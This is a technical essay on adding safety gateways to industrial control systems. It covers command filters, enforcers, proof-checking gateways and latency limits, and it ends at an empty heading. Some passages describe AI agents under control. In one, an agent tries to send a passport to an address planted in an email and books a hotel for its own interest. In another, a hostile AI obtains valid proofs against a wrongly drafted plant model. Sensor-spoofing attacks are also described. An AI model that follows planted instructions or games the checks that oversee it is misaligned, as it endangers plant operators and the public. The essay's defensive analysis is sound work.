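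Part of the design is also hard to retrofit. To track information flows, it adds code to every program before the PLC loads it and a module to the PLC's operating system. An old PLC may have no room for either. But the physics calculations and most of the rules run in the control centre, so an owner could probably use those without changing the PLC.

### When refusing a command is dangerous

When a gateway refuses a command, the machinery keeps doing what it was doing. If the waterworks pump is off, refusing "start" keeps it off. If the pump is running when the water reaches 480 cm, a gateway on the control-room line cannot help, because it can only block commands and cannot issue a stop command itself. An intruder who controls the operators' computer can therefore send "start" when the tank is half empty, which breaks no rule, and then send nothing more. The site will flood unless the PLC's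 own program or the float switch stops the pump.

A gateway needs to check even "stop" and "close" commands, because they can also be unsafe. In the three-tank plant that Lanotte and colleagues studied, a valve connects the first tank to the filters that supply the second, and whether it is safe to close the valve depends on the water levels in both tanks. Water enters the first tank faster than it leaves. The first tank can overflow if an attacker closes the valve when that tank is full, and the second can overflow if a gateway refuses to let the valve close when the second tank is full.

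Refusing a command can also interrupt a job halfway. In the Colombian blackout, an operator transferring circuits from one busbar (a heavy conductor that several lines share) to another made the wrong move and overloaded a breaker. Refusing that move would have been right, but it would have left the substation partly switched over, and the operator would have needed another way to finish. The gateway's error message should therefore name the rule that the command would break. Otherwise the operator may keep trying or use a bypass switch.

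Rejecting a program is usually less risky, because the PLC keeps running the old one. The exception is a program that repairs a dangerous fault.

The designs handle refused commands differently. C2 includes measures to keep the refusal of a legitimate but slightly wrong command from causing new unsafe behaviour, and McLaughlin reports that C2 introduced none in the six systems he tested. At the waterworks, for example, an operator might ask for a stopping level of 455 cm when the limit is 450. A gateway could refuse the command and leave the old level in place, or it could set 450 and tell the operator. Setting 450 is closer to what the operator wanted, but the gateway would then be issuing a command that nobody sent, so the designer has to be sure that the substitute is safe in every state of the plant.

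Enforcers go further by dropping forbidden commands before they reach the machinery and sending required commands that a corrupted PLC fails to send. In the waterworks example, the enforcer would switch the pump off when the 20 minutes ran out. This solves the problem of the missing stop, but the added box now has to be able to drive the pump's wiring, and a mistake in its rule can stop or start the pump when nobody has commanded it. Lanotte and colleagues' guarantee excludes cases where malware makes a PLC overrun its time limit, which would shut the PLC down, or where someone has altered the readings before they reach the enforcer.

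Etigowni and colleagues' software refuses the request and returns the decision to the operator. They recognise that a false alarm could block a legitimate request during an emergency. This is partly why they tracked information flows while the PLC was running, since methods that only analyse the program in advance raise too many false alarms.

At the waterworks, the gateway on the control-room line can check the water level before it passes a "start" command and pass every authenticated "stop" command. The float switch handles cases where a "stop" never arrives. An enforcer that can act on its own is easier to justify at a plant where several tanks affect each other.

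### Who writes the rules, and what happens when the plant changes

McLaughlin and colleagues expect process engineers to supply the rules, based on the safety requirements they used to design the plant. Somebody has to go to the box to change a rule, for instance with a USB stick that the box reads directly, because anyone who could change the rules over the network could remove the protection. McLaughlin and colleagues consider this a small burden, since the safety requirements of machinery change much less often than PLC programs do.

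Visiting all 100 waterworks to change one rule would cost $20,000, at two hours a visit and the $100 an hour assumed earlier. To avoid this cost, a company might allow remote updates, but it would then need strict control over who can approve a change. Tegmark and Omohundro's meta-contracts address this problem.

Lanotte and colleagues rule out changing an enforcer while it is running, since its rule depends only on the physics of the plant. But the rule can become wrong when someone changes the plant. If the waterworks replaces its pump with one that raises the water by 4 cm a minute, the water will rise from 450 cm to the brim in 12.5 minutes, but the old rule will still allow 20. The tank would overflow even though the enforcer applied its rule correctly. Replacing a pump therefore has to include a review of the rules, but the maintenance crew may not know that the enforcer exists.

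Etigowni and colleagues avoid part of this problem by recalculating the limits on each operator. When a breaker opens or a line goes out of service, the control centre's software updates its map of the grid and adjusts the limits to match, so the administrator does not have to rewrite a rule such as "below 90% of capacity". A script generated more than 24,000 of the about 25,000 lines in the rule file for the Polish grid, but people who know the grid still have to define special events, such as what counts as a generator failure. The recalculation also depends on the map being correct. If a crew replaces a line with a weaker one and nobody updates its capacity in the database, the software will approve too much current.

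Temporary changes to a safety rule are the easiest to forget. If the permanent rule includes the inspection hatch, and a switch on the cover detects when it is open, nobody has to change the rule for every repair. This requires a cable and one more term in the formula. If the crew cuts a hole in the tank that the engineer didn't foresee, somebody still has to change the rule by hand.

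## Requiring a machine-checked proof with each command

The filters and enforcers described so far determine for themselves whether a command would break a rule. In Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, whoever wants the machine to act supplies a proof that the action is safe, and the hardware only checks the proof. In an old plant, the gateway would do the checking. For a complicated plant, this could improve on a gateway that evaluates commands itself, but for a single water tank it would not.

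### Where the reasoning happens

The safety reasoning can happen in the gateway, in the computer that sends the command, or in a separate verifier. Its location determines how much software is added to the trusted computing base.

A *computing gateway* reads the water level, applies the world model and decides whether to allow the command. Its owner has to trust the code that does this, which is a few lines of arithmetic for one tank but might be a large general-purpose solver for a refinery.

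A *proof-checking gateway* requires the sender to find a proof for each command, then checks that proof. The owner has to trust the checker and the code that generates the statement to be proved. If the sender could choose the statement, a hostile AI system could attach a valid proof of something unrelated to the command. The gateway therefore has to build the statement itself from the command, its own copy of the world model and a fresh reading.

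A *signature-checking gateway* accepts any command that a trusted verifier has examined and signed. It is the simplest kind to build, because it does little more than a box that authenticates commands. However, the trusted computing base then includes the verifier's computer, its operating system, its signing key and the staff who can reach that key. The signed approval must also name the command, the sensor reading it was based on and a short period of validity. Otherwise an intruder could record an approval issued when a tank was half empty and replay it when the tank is nearly full. One verifier could serve all 100 of the company's sites, but anyone who stole its key could then sign commands for every site.

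| Design | Work at the gateway | What joins the trusted computing base |
|---|---|---|
| Computing gateway | Find the answer | The model's code and any solver it uses |
| Proof-checking gateway | Check the sender's argument | The proof checker and the code that forms the statement |
| Signature-checking gateway | Check a signature | The signature code, the remote verifier, its key and its staff |

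All these designs also depend on the world model, the safety specification and the sensor readings. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) lists similar dependencies for software agents with rules written in Lean, a formal proof language with a small proof checker at its core. The owner has to trust that checker, the definitions people encoded, and the declared assumptions about the outside world. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions, but not that they are true.

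### A proof for one pump command

Suppose another of the company's sites has a smaller tank that fills much faster than the one in the earlier examples. Its floor area is 10 square metres, and the water must never rise above 4.0 m. The pump delivers 0.05 cubic metres a second, which raises the level by 5 mm a second. The PLC accepts commands to run the pump for a set number of seconds, but the pump keeps running for 20 s after that time ends. The level sensor can be off by up to 0.05 m.

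The sensor reads 3.2 m, and an AI system that runs the plant asks for a run. The true level may be as high as 3.25 m, which leaves 0.75 m. At 5 mm a second, the water takes 150 s to rise that far. The slow stop uses up 20 s, so a run of up to 130 s is safe. For any reading, in metres, the longest safe run in seconds is

(4.0 − reading − 0.05) / 0.005 − 20

A proof that a checker confirms step by step can use an invariant, a statement that stays true at every step. Here the invariant is that h + 0.005r is at most 4.0, where h is the water level and r is the number of seconds of pumping left, including the slow stop. For a 130-second run, h + 0.005r starts at no more than 3.25 + 0.005 × 150 = 4.0. During each second of pumping, h rises by at most 0.005 and r falls by 1, so the sum never grows. Since r is never negative, h can never exceed 4.0.

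The proof assumes that the pump was off when the sensor took the reading. If the pump might have been running for 30 s since the reading, the longest safe run falls to 100 s. The town's demand can only lower the water level, so the proof can leave demand out.

A gateway that computes the check itself gets the same answer with a few subtractions and one division. A general proof checker is a much larger program, so requiring a proof here would enlarge the trusted computing base without any benefit.

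Requiring a proof is more useful when a safety argument takes much more computation to find than to check. Suppose twenty tanks share pumps and valves, and water can flow between them. Finding an invariant that covers the whole network might take a powerful computer hours. Checking a proposed invariant takes much less work, because the checker only has to confirm that the present state satisfies it, that no step in the model can break it, and that no tank overflows while it holds. McLaughlin and colleagues' Trusted Safety Verifier did its own search on a Raspberry Pi, whereas a proof-checking gateway could leave the search to an engineering workstation.

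A supplied proof also lets the sender use plans that the gateway's designer did not foresee. Suppose the small tank has a drain that removes water as fast as the pump adds it. The AI system could ask for a 200-second run with the drain open for the first 100 s. The level would stay at or below 3.25 m for those 100 s and then rise to 3.85 m. The formula above allows only 130 s, so a gateway using it would refuse this plan. A proof-checking gateway could accept it if its model included the drain. But if the drain then failed to open, the water would reach 4.35 m.

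### Proof-carrying code

Tegmark and Omohundro credit proof-carrying code to Necula's 1998 thesis, but Necula and Peter Lee had published a working version in 1996, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. They wanted a kernel, the core program of an operating system, to run untrusted code at full speed without risking damage to the kernel's memory.

The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy. It contains a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula, axioms for reasoning about such formulas, and a precondition, which states what the kernel guarantees will be true when it starts the program. If the formula follows from the precondition and the axioms, the program is safe. The supplier constructs a proof of the formula and ships it with the program, and the kernel checks the proof before running the program.

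In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table in which each user has a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both, but it may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. Suppose a program reads the tag, stops if it is zero and otherwise writes the data word. Its formula requires that reading the tag is safe, and that writing the data word is safe whenever the tag is not zero. The precondition guarantees both, so the proof is short. If somebody deletes the test, the formula requires that writing is always safe. That does not follow from the precondition, so nobody can supply a valid proof. The kernel can therefore catch tampering without a signature, unless the altered program is also safe.

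Necula and Lee tested the method on network packet filters, small programs that pick out particular messages from network traffic. They wrote several by hand in assembly language. Each proof took 1 to 3 ms to check and was checked only once, after which the filter ran with no further safety checks. The filters ran faster than those made safe by other methods of the time, which added run-time checks or restricted the programming language.

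An assembler produced these proofs automatically, but Necula and Lee warned that this would not work for every program. They considered automating proof writing one of the most serious obstacles to wide use. Work on the approach continues in operating systems. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified proof checker inside the kernel for BPF programs, which descend from one of the packet-filter systems in Necula and Lee's comparison.

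The measurements support the claim that checking a proof takes little computation, at least for short programs and properties of computer memory. The advantage is smaller for commands to machinery. A kernel can check a program once and run it a million times, because the proof covers every input that the precondition allows. The safety of a pump command depends on the water level, so each command needs a new proof, or at least a new check that the conditions of an old proof still hold.

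### Evidence from a car's controller

Among designs for physical systems, the closest to a proof-checking gateway is one for self-driving cars, which Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) describe in *Certified Control*. They argue that an ordinary safety monitor, which has to interpret the road for itself, cannot be simple enough to verify, avoid braking without cause, and react to real dangers all at once. In snow, for example, a simple monitor mistakes snowflakes for obstacles, while one that can filter out snow is too complex to verify.

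Their answer is to let the complicated controller do the interpreting and make it justify itself. With each proposed action, the controller sends a certificate containing selected sensor readings, and the sensor signs its readings so that the controller cannot invent any. The example uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances by bouncing laser light off objects. The controller removes the points that it takes for snowflakes and sends the rest. The monitor then tests three things:

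- every point is farther away than the car's stopping distance;
- the points reach across the whole lane, from side to side and from bottom to top;
- no gap between neighbouring points is larger than a set size.

If all three conditions hold, nothing taller and wider than the gaps can be standing within the stopping distance. Jackson and colleagues checked this argument with an automatic solver for rows of up to 100 points. They verified the monitor's code by hand.

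The researchers tested the system on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car. When they dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow, the monitor accepted the certificate and the car could continue. They then altered the controller so that it wrongly discarded thin obstacles, and used plastic cables to simulate fallen branches. The discarded points left a gap, so the monitor rejected the certificate.

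The monitor had 32 lines of code and the controller 2,162. Most of that difference comes from two general-purpose libraries, which account for 2,064 of the controller's lines, while the code that builds the certificate takes only 98. The libraries would have joined the trusted computing base if the monitor had done the filtering, so having the controller do it kept the trusted code smaller. Jackson and colleagues reduced the monitor further by making the controller send the points already sorted. A gateway designer could likewise require the sender to arrange its evidence so that the check needs almost no computation.

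The sensors and actuators stay in the trusted base. An object thinner than the permitted gap can stand in the road while the certificate remains valid. A bug in the controller can also produce a bad certificate on a clear road, causing a needless stop. Jackson and colleagues admit that this is a problem where stopping is itself risky, as it would be for a sewage pump.

Old plants also present the difficulty that an analogue level sensor cannot sign its readings. Jackson and colleagues mention a variant that suits such plants better, in which the monitor has its own sensor and the controller only indicates where to look. At the small tank, the gateway would need its own connection to a level sensor.

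### Proofs and certificates from AI agents

The closest counterpart to Tegmark and Omohundro's rule for AI systems applies to software rather than machinery. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent must attach a Lean proof to every action it takes through a tool, such as making a payment or sending a document. A program called the Airlock forms the statement to be proved, checks the proof and performs the action only if the proof is correct. Otherwise, the agent gets an error message and can try again.

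The proof must show two things in every situation compatible with what the agent can see. Every outcome that the tool's model allows must satisfy the contract, including outcomes partway through the action, and the model must allow at least one outcome. Without the second condition, an action that the model did not cover would pass automatically, because a claim about "every outcome" is true when there are no outcomes. A gateway at the small tank would have the same problem if its model covered only levels up to 4.0 m and it received a reading of 4.2 m.

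Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the system with a travel agency's agent that has a budget of €2,000 for a family's trip. The Airlock holds the family's passport, and the agent can only ask the Airlock to send it. The agent first tries to book a partner hotel that has no rating, and later asks the Airlock to send the passport to an address planted in an email. The agent cannot prove that either action is compliant, so neither goes ahead. The Airlock does not need to detect the agent's self-interest or the planted instruction.

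They also account for the time checking takes. The agent's proof must still hold if conditions change within stated limits while the Airlock checks it, which generalizes the 30-second allowance at the tank. They have checked the system's theory in Lean but leave practical evaluation to later work, including how long agents take to find proofs and how many requests expire before a proof is found.

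Other recent systems for AI agents use the language of proof but do not require the agent to supply a proof. *LEANGUARD* (2026) is a computing gateway of this kind. The host program intercepts each action and takes the facts it needs from its own records, so the agent cannot satisfy a rule by claiming that a customer has agreed. The host also records each approved action before carrying it out, which stops an agent from repeating a single-use action while the outcome is unknown. A plant needs the same precaution. Without it, an AI system could send two 130-second runs, each provably safe at a reading of 3.2 m, and the water could reach 4.75 m if the PLC carried them out one after the other.

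*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) is inspired by Necula's work but gives the task to a solver. The solver looks for values that satisfy the current state, the proposed action and the safety rules together, and approves the action if it finds any. This is sound when every value is known, but the true level in the tank could be anywhere from 3.15 to 3.25 m. The solver would approve a run of 150 s because the rules are satisfied at 3.15 m, even though the run would take the water to 4.10 m if the true level was 3.25 m. A gateway should instead use the solver to look for a case that breaks the rule, and pass the command only if there is none.

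A formal proof can be long, and sending 10,000 characters over the waterworks' serial line at 1,200 bits per second would take about a minute and a half. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a short cryptographic certificate instead, which could suit slow lines. The receiver can check the certificate without repeating the agent's computation, but the owner would also have to trust the cryptography.

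*Governable AI* (2025) describes the design most similar to the signature-checking gateway. One module turns whatever the AI system proposes into an acceptable command, and another handles signatures. The proof that the AI system cannot break the mechanism depends on strong assumptions. One is that some rule exists that makes every command acceptable in every state of the plant. Another is that two different messages never produce the same hash, a short fingerprint of a message. Real hash functions have a limited number of outputs, so such pairs must exist, although good functions make them impractical to find.

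### How the tank overflows with a valid proof

The proof for the 130-second run is about the model, so it stays correct whatever happens at the site. Suppose the tank has an old inlet pipe that is missing from the drawings and lets in 0.02 cubic metres a second. The level then rises by 7 mm a second instead of 5. Over the 150 seconds until the pump stops, it rises 1.05 m and reaches as much as 4.30 m. Even if the true starting level was at the low end of the sensor's error range, the water reaches 4.20 m.

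Now suppose the inlet does not exist, but the sensor reports 3.2 m when the true level is 3.8 m. The gateway allows 130 s and the water rises 0.75 m, to 4.55 m. In both cases the proof checker worked correctly, and checking the proof again would not reveal anything wrong.

False sensor readings are a practical problem. In *Discovering Blind-Trust Vulnerabilities in PLC Binaries via State Machine Recovery*, Dong, Raj and colleagues describe a PLC that fills a tank using a low sensor and a high sensor. When the low sensor signals, the PLC starts the pump without checking the high one, so someone with physical access to the low sensor can make it signal falsely and overflow the tank. Their tool found 17 flaws of this kind in 22 binaries compiled from real-world PLC programs. The sample is small and leaves out the proprietary formats of makers such as Siemens and Rockwell, so it cannot show how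 common the flaw is in working plants. Requiring the high sensor to be off before the pump starts would fix the flaw in the tank example.

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues also falsified readings on real equipment in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*. They used a room-sized water-treatment plant in which a PLC adds acid when the water becomes too alkaline. They inserted a device into the plant's unauthenticated network and reported a falsely high pH, so the PLC kept the acid pump running and the water became dangerously acidic. The test shows that attackers can use inline devices too, and that a gateway leaves the PLC open to this kind of attack if it authenticates commands to the PLC but accepts unauthenticated readings.

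### Comparing the model with the plant as it runs

ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, is meant to detect when a plant stops behaving like its model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) introduces it with the same warning as the tank example, that a proof about a model protects the real system only to the extent that the model matches that system.

Engineers first model the system as a loop in which the controller makes a decision and the physical process responds, and they prove that the safety property holds however many times the loop repeats. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that ModelPlex then derives a formula comparing the state before one pass through the loop with the state after it. The formula is true only if the model could have produced that change. Software can evaluate it while the plant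 runs to check the decisions of an unverified controller and whether the plant is responding as the model allows. The derivation comes with its own proof, so engineers don't have to write the check by hand and trust that it is right. The 2018 paper extends the method to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state.

At the small tank, such a monitor would allow the reading to rise by 5 mm a second, plus 0.10 m because the sensor could err in opposite directions at the start and end. The unknown inlet adds another 2 mm a second. The monitor detects the mismatch after 50 s if the sensor's error stays constant, and after up to 100 s if the error swings from one extreme to the other. Allowing 20 s for the pump to stop, the water is then at 3.99 m at worst. That is just inside the limit, but the inlet is still running, and the water would cross the limit within 5 s unless something let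 water out.

The monitor would not detect the false sensor, because the sensor reports 3.2 m and then a steady rise of 5 mm a second, exactly as the model predicts. Urbina and colleagues likewise found that falsified sensor readings are harder to detect than falsified commands to actuators. In their tests, adding up small differences between prediction and reading over time helped more than judging each difference separately. But this method cannot detect false readings that follow the model exactly, because there is no difference to add up.

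A second, independent measurement deals with both failures. A float switch at 3.85 m that cuts the pump's power would limit the water to 3.95 m with the false sensor and 3.99 m with the unknown inlet, allowing the same 20 s for the pump to stop. The switch needs no proof, but it can stick, so an owner who relies on it has to test it.

### The dispute over the world model

Critics of Tegmark and Omohundro have focused on this gap between model and world. Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that people can at best roughly approximate how machines behave in the physical world. He cites the verified software of the Perseverance Mars lander. The verification covered faults in the program, which by one analysis account for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, but not the landing itself.

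Dickson's objection about inspection matters most for a retrofit. Even if a proof about a machine is correct, the owner has to know that the machine on the floor matches the one in the proof, with no different part or hidden connection. He concludes that such guarantees would need intensive and continuous physical inspection. The unknown inlet at the tank is one such mismatch, and an old plant has had decades to accumulate others.

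Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that asking for a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather list the dangers directly and ask why each would or would not occur. He also warns about proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact. He supports formal verification as one method among several but objects to exaggerated claims for it.

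Omohundro replies that engineers already handle a complicated world by designing things so that simple models and conservative rules are enough. He says that he and Tegmark never meant a DNA synthesiser, an example critics often attack, to work out which sequences are harmless. A safety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would only have to block everything else, which is much more achievable. The synthesiser would then resemble the protocol filter at the waterworks, because the people who write the list would make the hard judgements.

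Some of his other arguments are weaker. He points out that physicists have a complete theory of everyday matter, but you can't work out from the laws of physics which pipes enter a particular tank. He also argues from Gödel's completeness theorem that any safety property a system has must have a proof. The theorem covers only what follows from the axioms, and the problem at the tank is that the axioms leave out a pipe.

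Nora Ammann, who wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Dalrymple and others, has a better answer, which is that a model need not be exact as long as it errs on the safe side. The model can allow a range of inflows and sensor errors, and the proof must then cover all of them. This table applies her suggestion to the small tank at a reading of 3.2 m.

| What the model allows for | Longest provable run |
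|---|---|
| Inflow of 0.05 cubic metres a second, sensor error up to 0.05 m | 130 s |
| Inflow up to 0.07 cubic metres a second until the pump stops | 87 s |
| Sensor error up to 0.6 m | 20 s |
| Both wider ranges | 8 s |

The method works, but it reduces usable capacity, and someone has to choose the ranges. An engineer can justify the limit on inflow if the inlet pipe is too narrow to carry more, but a limit on a sensor's error is harder to justify when an intruder can make the sensor report anything. The model can also become too conservative to be useful. If it assumed that the extra inflow could continue indefinitely with no outflow, the tank would overflow even with the pump off, and no command would be provably safe.

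Ammann recommends the approach for fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids, and doubts that it suits chatbots or anything that depends on what individual people do. Like the 2024 paper, she suggests monitoring and a backup controller, but she also proposes proving safety over short periods. At the tank, that could mean approving runs of 20 s and taking a new reading before each one.

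For equipment like this, Ammann's position seems stronger than Dickson's general scepticism, because people can write a useful and cautious model of a tank. But Dickson is right that the model then depends on inspection, and the guarantee is only as reliable as the most recent inspection.

### What cheaper proofs change

Writing proofs used to be the main expense. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, a verified operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines that needed about 200,000 lines of handwritten proof and 25 to 30 person-years of work. Few plant owners could pay for anything similar.

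AI systems have certainly reduced the work of producing proofs, although it is hard to say by how much. In early 2025, Ammann reported that the success rate of automated provers on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. The success rates that Tegmark reported for verified software are also from 2025. Ciliberto and colleagues write that AI is removing the historic cost of formal methods, and they mention 2026 work in which a language model helped develop a substantial proof that a compiler is correct. They do not give a figure for the saving, and the hours saved on an industrial proof cannot be calculated from success rates on benchmark problems.

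An AI system that wrote the proofs would save almost nothing at the small tank, because Lean's ordinary automation can already handle this kind of arithmetic. The expensive work there is measuring the floor, timing the pump, testing the sensor and finding out what else is connected. The earlier estimate for checking the effects of commands was 200 hours of engineering at each of 100 sites, or $2 million. If proof writing took a quarter of those hours, an AI system that did it for free would save $500,000. The other $1.5 million would still be spent on the models, the rules, and testing them on site.

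AI systems can help with part of that too. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest agents that draft formal rules from plain descriptions and search for outcomes that the rules permit but nobody wanted. An agent could also compare years of logged levels with the model and flag nights when the tank filled faster than predicted. But it could not find an inlet that was shut throughout the logged period, or show that the sensor readings in the logs were accurate.

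The checker will reject a false proof even from a hostile AI system, so it does not matter who wrote the proof, but nothing in the gateway checks the model. If an AI system wrote 0.04 instead of 0.05 for the pump's inflow, it could obtain valid proofs for runs of up to 167 s, and a run that long would raise the water to about 4.19 m. If the same system both runs the plant and drafts its model, a person has to compare each number in the model with the plant before the gateway uses the model.

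## Meeting time limits and deciding what happens when the gateway fails

A correct check is useless if it finishes too late, and every gateway eventually fails. How much either problem matters depends mostly on the speed of the process. The waterworks pump raises the water by 2 cm a minute, so a "stop" command that arrives five seconds late lets the level rise by less than 2 mm. In a substation, a breaker that opens five seconds late could wreck a transformer.

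### How much time different plants allow

Most water and gas sites can wait seconds for a command, and electricity control centres work in cycles of 2 to 4 seconds. Control loops inside a plant are faster. *A multi-layered embedded intrusion detection framework for programmable logic controllers* (2025) uses a 50 ms control deadline for an oil and gas plant.

Substations allow much less time. In substations built to the IEC 61850 standard, a protective relay sends its order to open a breaker as a GOOSE message. Cibin, Boringa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of a Low-Latency, High-Accuracy Intrusion Prevention System for Digital Substations*, put the limit for protection messages at 3 ms, while *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026) gives 4 ms. SEL defines the transfer time as the time from when the sending device hands over the data until the receiving device collects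 it, including coding and decoding at both ends, so a gateway can use only the time left after those steps.

The relay also depends on a stream of current and voltage measurements, called sampled values. The stream carries 4,000 messages a second on a 50 Hz grid and 4,800 on a 60 Hz grid, or one every 250 or 208 µs (millionths of a second), respectively. According to SEL, some protection functions may stop working if the stream pauses for as little as half a millisecond.

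Synchronised motion control has the strictest time limits. In a printing press or packaging line, dozens of motors have to keep in step. EtherCAT and the fastest form of PROFINET both support cycles well under a millisecond, with variation of about 1 µs. EtherCAT devices read and change a message while it passes through them, so a gateway that stops the message to inspect it conflicts with the protocol's design.

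### Where the delay comes from

An inline device on Ethernet receives the message, finds the fields it needs, compares them with its rules and sends the message on. Receiving a 200-character message at 100 million bits per second takes 16 µs. If the outgoing port is busy with a full-length message, the wait can add another 120 µs.

Checking a command may take only a few microseconds, but a general-purpose computer adds more delay. Its operating system has to notice the message and start the right program, which may have to wait for other tasks. This delay varies from one message to the next, which engineers call jitter.

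Jitter, or variation in delay, can do more harm than a longer but constant delay. Suppose a controller sends a motor a new position every millisecond, and the motor reads its latest command 0.6 ms after each one is sent. If the gateway always adds 0.5 ms, every command arrives in time. If it adds 0.9 ms to one command and 0.1 ms to the next, the average is still 0.5 ms, but the first command arrives too late for the first reading, and the second overwrites it before the next reading. *Programmable Cycle-Specified Queue for Long-Distance Industrial Deterministic Packet Scheduling* (2024) describes the same effect, in which a command that arrives too early makes the one before it invalid. A gateway can remove jitter by delaying every message by the same total time, but then every message takes as long as the slowest.

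A PLC can turn a tiny delay into a larger one because it reads its inputs once per scan. If a gateway adds 0.25 ms in front of a PLC with a 10 ms scan, about one message in 40 just misses a reading and waits another 10 ms. Newer PLCs add less delay because their scans are shorter. *CoRT* (2019), a description of a test bed for control equipment, gives scan times of 0.14 to 0.30 ms for an idle Siemens S7-1211C.

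### What industrial firewalls add

Cheminod, Durante and colleagues (2018) observe in *Performance Evaluation and Modeling of an Industrial Application-Layer Firewall* that most makers do not publish the delay their firewalls add. They built a simple model of one commercial firewall that filters Modbus TCP, and its predictions matched laboratory measurements well.

Cheminod, Durante and colleagues (2016) compared two industrial firewalls with a conventional one in *Performance of Firewalls for Industrial Applications*. According to Zvabva, Zavarsky and Butakov (2018), in *On the Challenges of Achieving IEC 62443 Security Requirements*, the industrial firewalls took about twice as long as the conventional one, which could not inspect Modbus commands. The extra time may come from the inspection or from slower hardware.

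Cereia, Cibrario Bertolotti and colleagues tested the Tofino industrial firewall with its protection switched off, with basic rules, and with full Modbus inspection (*Latency Evaluation of a Firewall for Industrial Networks*, 2014). Zvabva and colleagues, summarising tests of the same product, report that the delay grew with the number of Modbus rules and became unpredictable.

Their own experiment, a student project, put three Linux firewalls in a row between a Modbus controller and a simulated PLC. With 18 Modbus rules on each firewall, a request took 1.7 ms on average to pass through all three, but the slowest took 19 ms. No messages were lost, although the computers had to resend more of them as the number of rules grew. The figures are rough because the test sent a request every 0.1 ms, far more often than most plants would, and some averages in the tables are smaller than the minimum.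 Still, a designer who looked only at the average would think this arrangement fast enough for a substation trip, but the slowest request took six times the limit.

An owner can test an installed line without special instruments. In *Performance Impact of Commercial Industrial Firewalls on Networked Control Systems*, Cheminod, Durante and colleagues (2016) propose a way for non-experts to estimate roughly how much firewall delay a control system can tolerate. As Zvabva and colleagues describe it, the tester finds a safe margin by shortening the communication timeouts. At the waterworks, a technician would do this with the pump isolated.

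### Inspection in faster hardware

Cibin and colleagues tried to meet the substation limit with a Raspberry Pi 5 placed between a network switch and a commercial relay. The Pi examined every sampled-value message and discarded those whose arrival times suggested an intruder had injected them. The researchers rebuilt its operating system to reduce jitter, so that urgent work could interrupt almost anything else.

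They simulated 1,000 short circuits in each arrangement. The Pi added 96 µs to the relay's response time when it only forwarded messages, and 248 µs when it also checked them. The response time varied by about 2.6 ms from run to run, so each average is uncertain by roughly 80 µs, and the 96 µs could be mostly due to chance. Their direct timing of each message, which averaged 99 µs with a standard deviation of 122 µs, is more reliable. The 248 µs is encouraging because it is about a twelfth of the 3 ms limit. However, the Pi checked only the incoming measurements, and the relay's trip orders passed through it unchecked.

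Without the check, an injected stream of false measurements made the relay stop working, and it failed to clear a simulated short circuit. With the Pi in place, the relay cleared the fault.

Dedicated chips are faster, and their delays vary less. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for one task, which avoids the delays an operating system adds. PAC World's *New architecture for GOOSE and SMV messages* reports a claim by the chip designer SoC-e that its circuit authenticates and encrypts substation messages in under 7 µs. Wu, Lu and Huang (2026), in *Cyber Sentinels*, describe an FPGA inside a plug-in module for an ordinary Ethernet switch, which inspects message contents with a delay of microseconds. All three work for Moxa, which makes industrial network equipment. Neither claim comes with an independent test.

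In *Ultra-Low Latency User-Plane Cyberattack Detection in SDN-based Smart Grids*, Akem, Gucciardo and Fiore (2024) ran a small machine-learning model inside a programmable network switch. It sorted DNP3 traffic into normal messages and six kinds of attack with 99% accuracy, in at most 356 nanoseconds. (The switch's Intel Tofino chip is unrelated to the Tofino firewall.) But the model uses only header fields such as message length and port number, so it cannot distinguish an order to open a breaker from an order to close one. The chip's small memory and limit on operations per message would also rule out most models of a physical process. If even some of the 1% of messages it misclassified were genuine commands, a gateway that dropped them would be worse than no gateway.

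### Matching checks to time limits

The table compares the checks from earlier sections with these limits. It assumes a fast network, because on a slow serial line, sending the authentication tag alone can take longer than a whole substation trip.

| Process | Time available | Checks while the command waits | Work to finish in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank levels | Seconds to minutes | Authentication, filtering, a model of the tank, a proof | Checking new programs |
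| Grid control from a control centre | Seconds | Authentication, filtering, a model of the whole grid | Writing and testing the rules |
| Fast plant control loop | About 50 ms | Authentication, filtering, short formulas | Large physical calculations |
| Substation trip | 3 ms in total | Authentication, message counters, a short filter list | All physical calculations |
| Synchronised motion | Under 1 ms, with about 1 µs of variation | Perhaps a list of permitted addresses | Speed limits, position limits, program checks |

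Etigowni and colleagues' grid calculation took under 150 ms, which suits an operator's command but not a 50 ms loop. For substation trips, Herath, Liu and colleagues (*Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security*, 2025) tested a tag, a set of rules about message counters, and both together on a simulated relay. All three stayed within the time limit. The tag alone accepted a recorded trip order that an attacker resent, because the recording carried a valid tag, but the counter rules caught it. A substation gateway therefore needs both checks, and probably has time to run them.

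Firewall maker Belden's blog, *Industrial Cybersecurity*, concedes that a simple access list may be the only filtering option for fast motion. Such a list checks addresses but not what a command would do. It is usually better to check the program before the machine starts and set speed limits in the drives.

A gateway can also run a slow check before a command arrives. For example, it could calculate once a second whether closing a particular breaker would be safe and store "yes" or "no", then look up the answer when a command arrives. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered results applies here, so the gateway should discard the answer after a second or two, or as soon as any breaker moves.

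The gateway should also treat commands to open and close a breaker differently. There is time for software to model the grid before an operator closes a breaker. But when a relay orders a breaker to open during a short circuit, that modeling would take too long, and blocking the command may be worse than passing a false one. The gateway should therefore run only fast checks that the command is genuine.

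### How a gateway fails open

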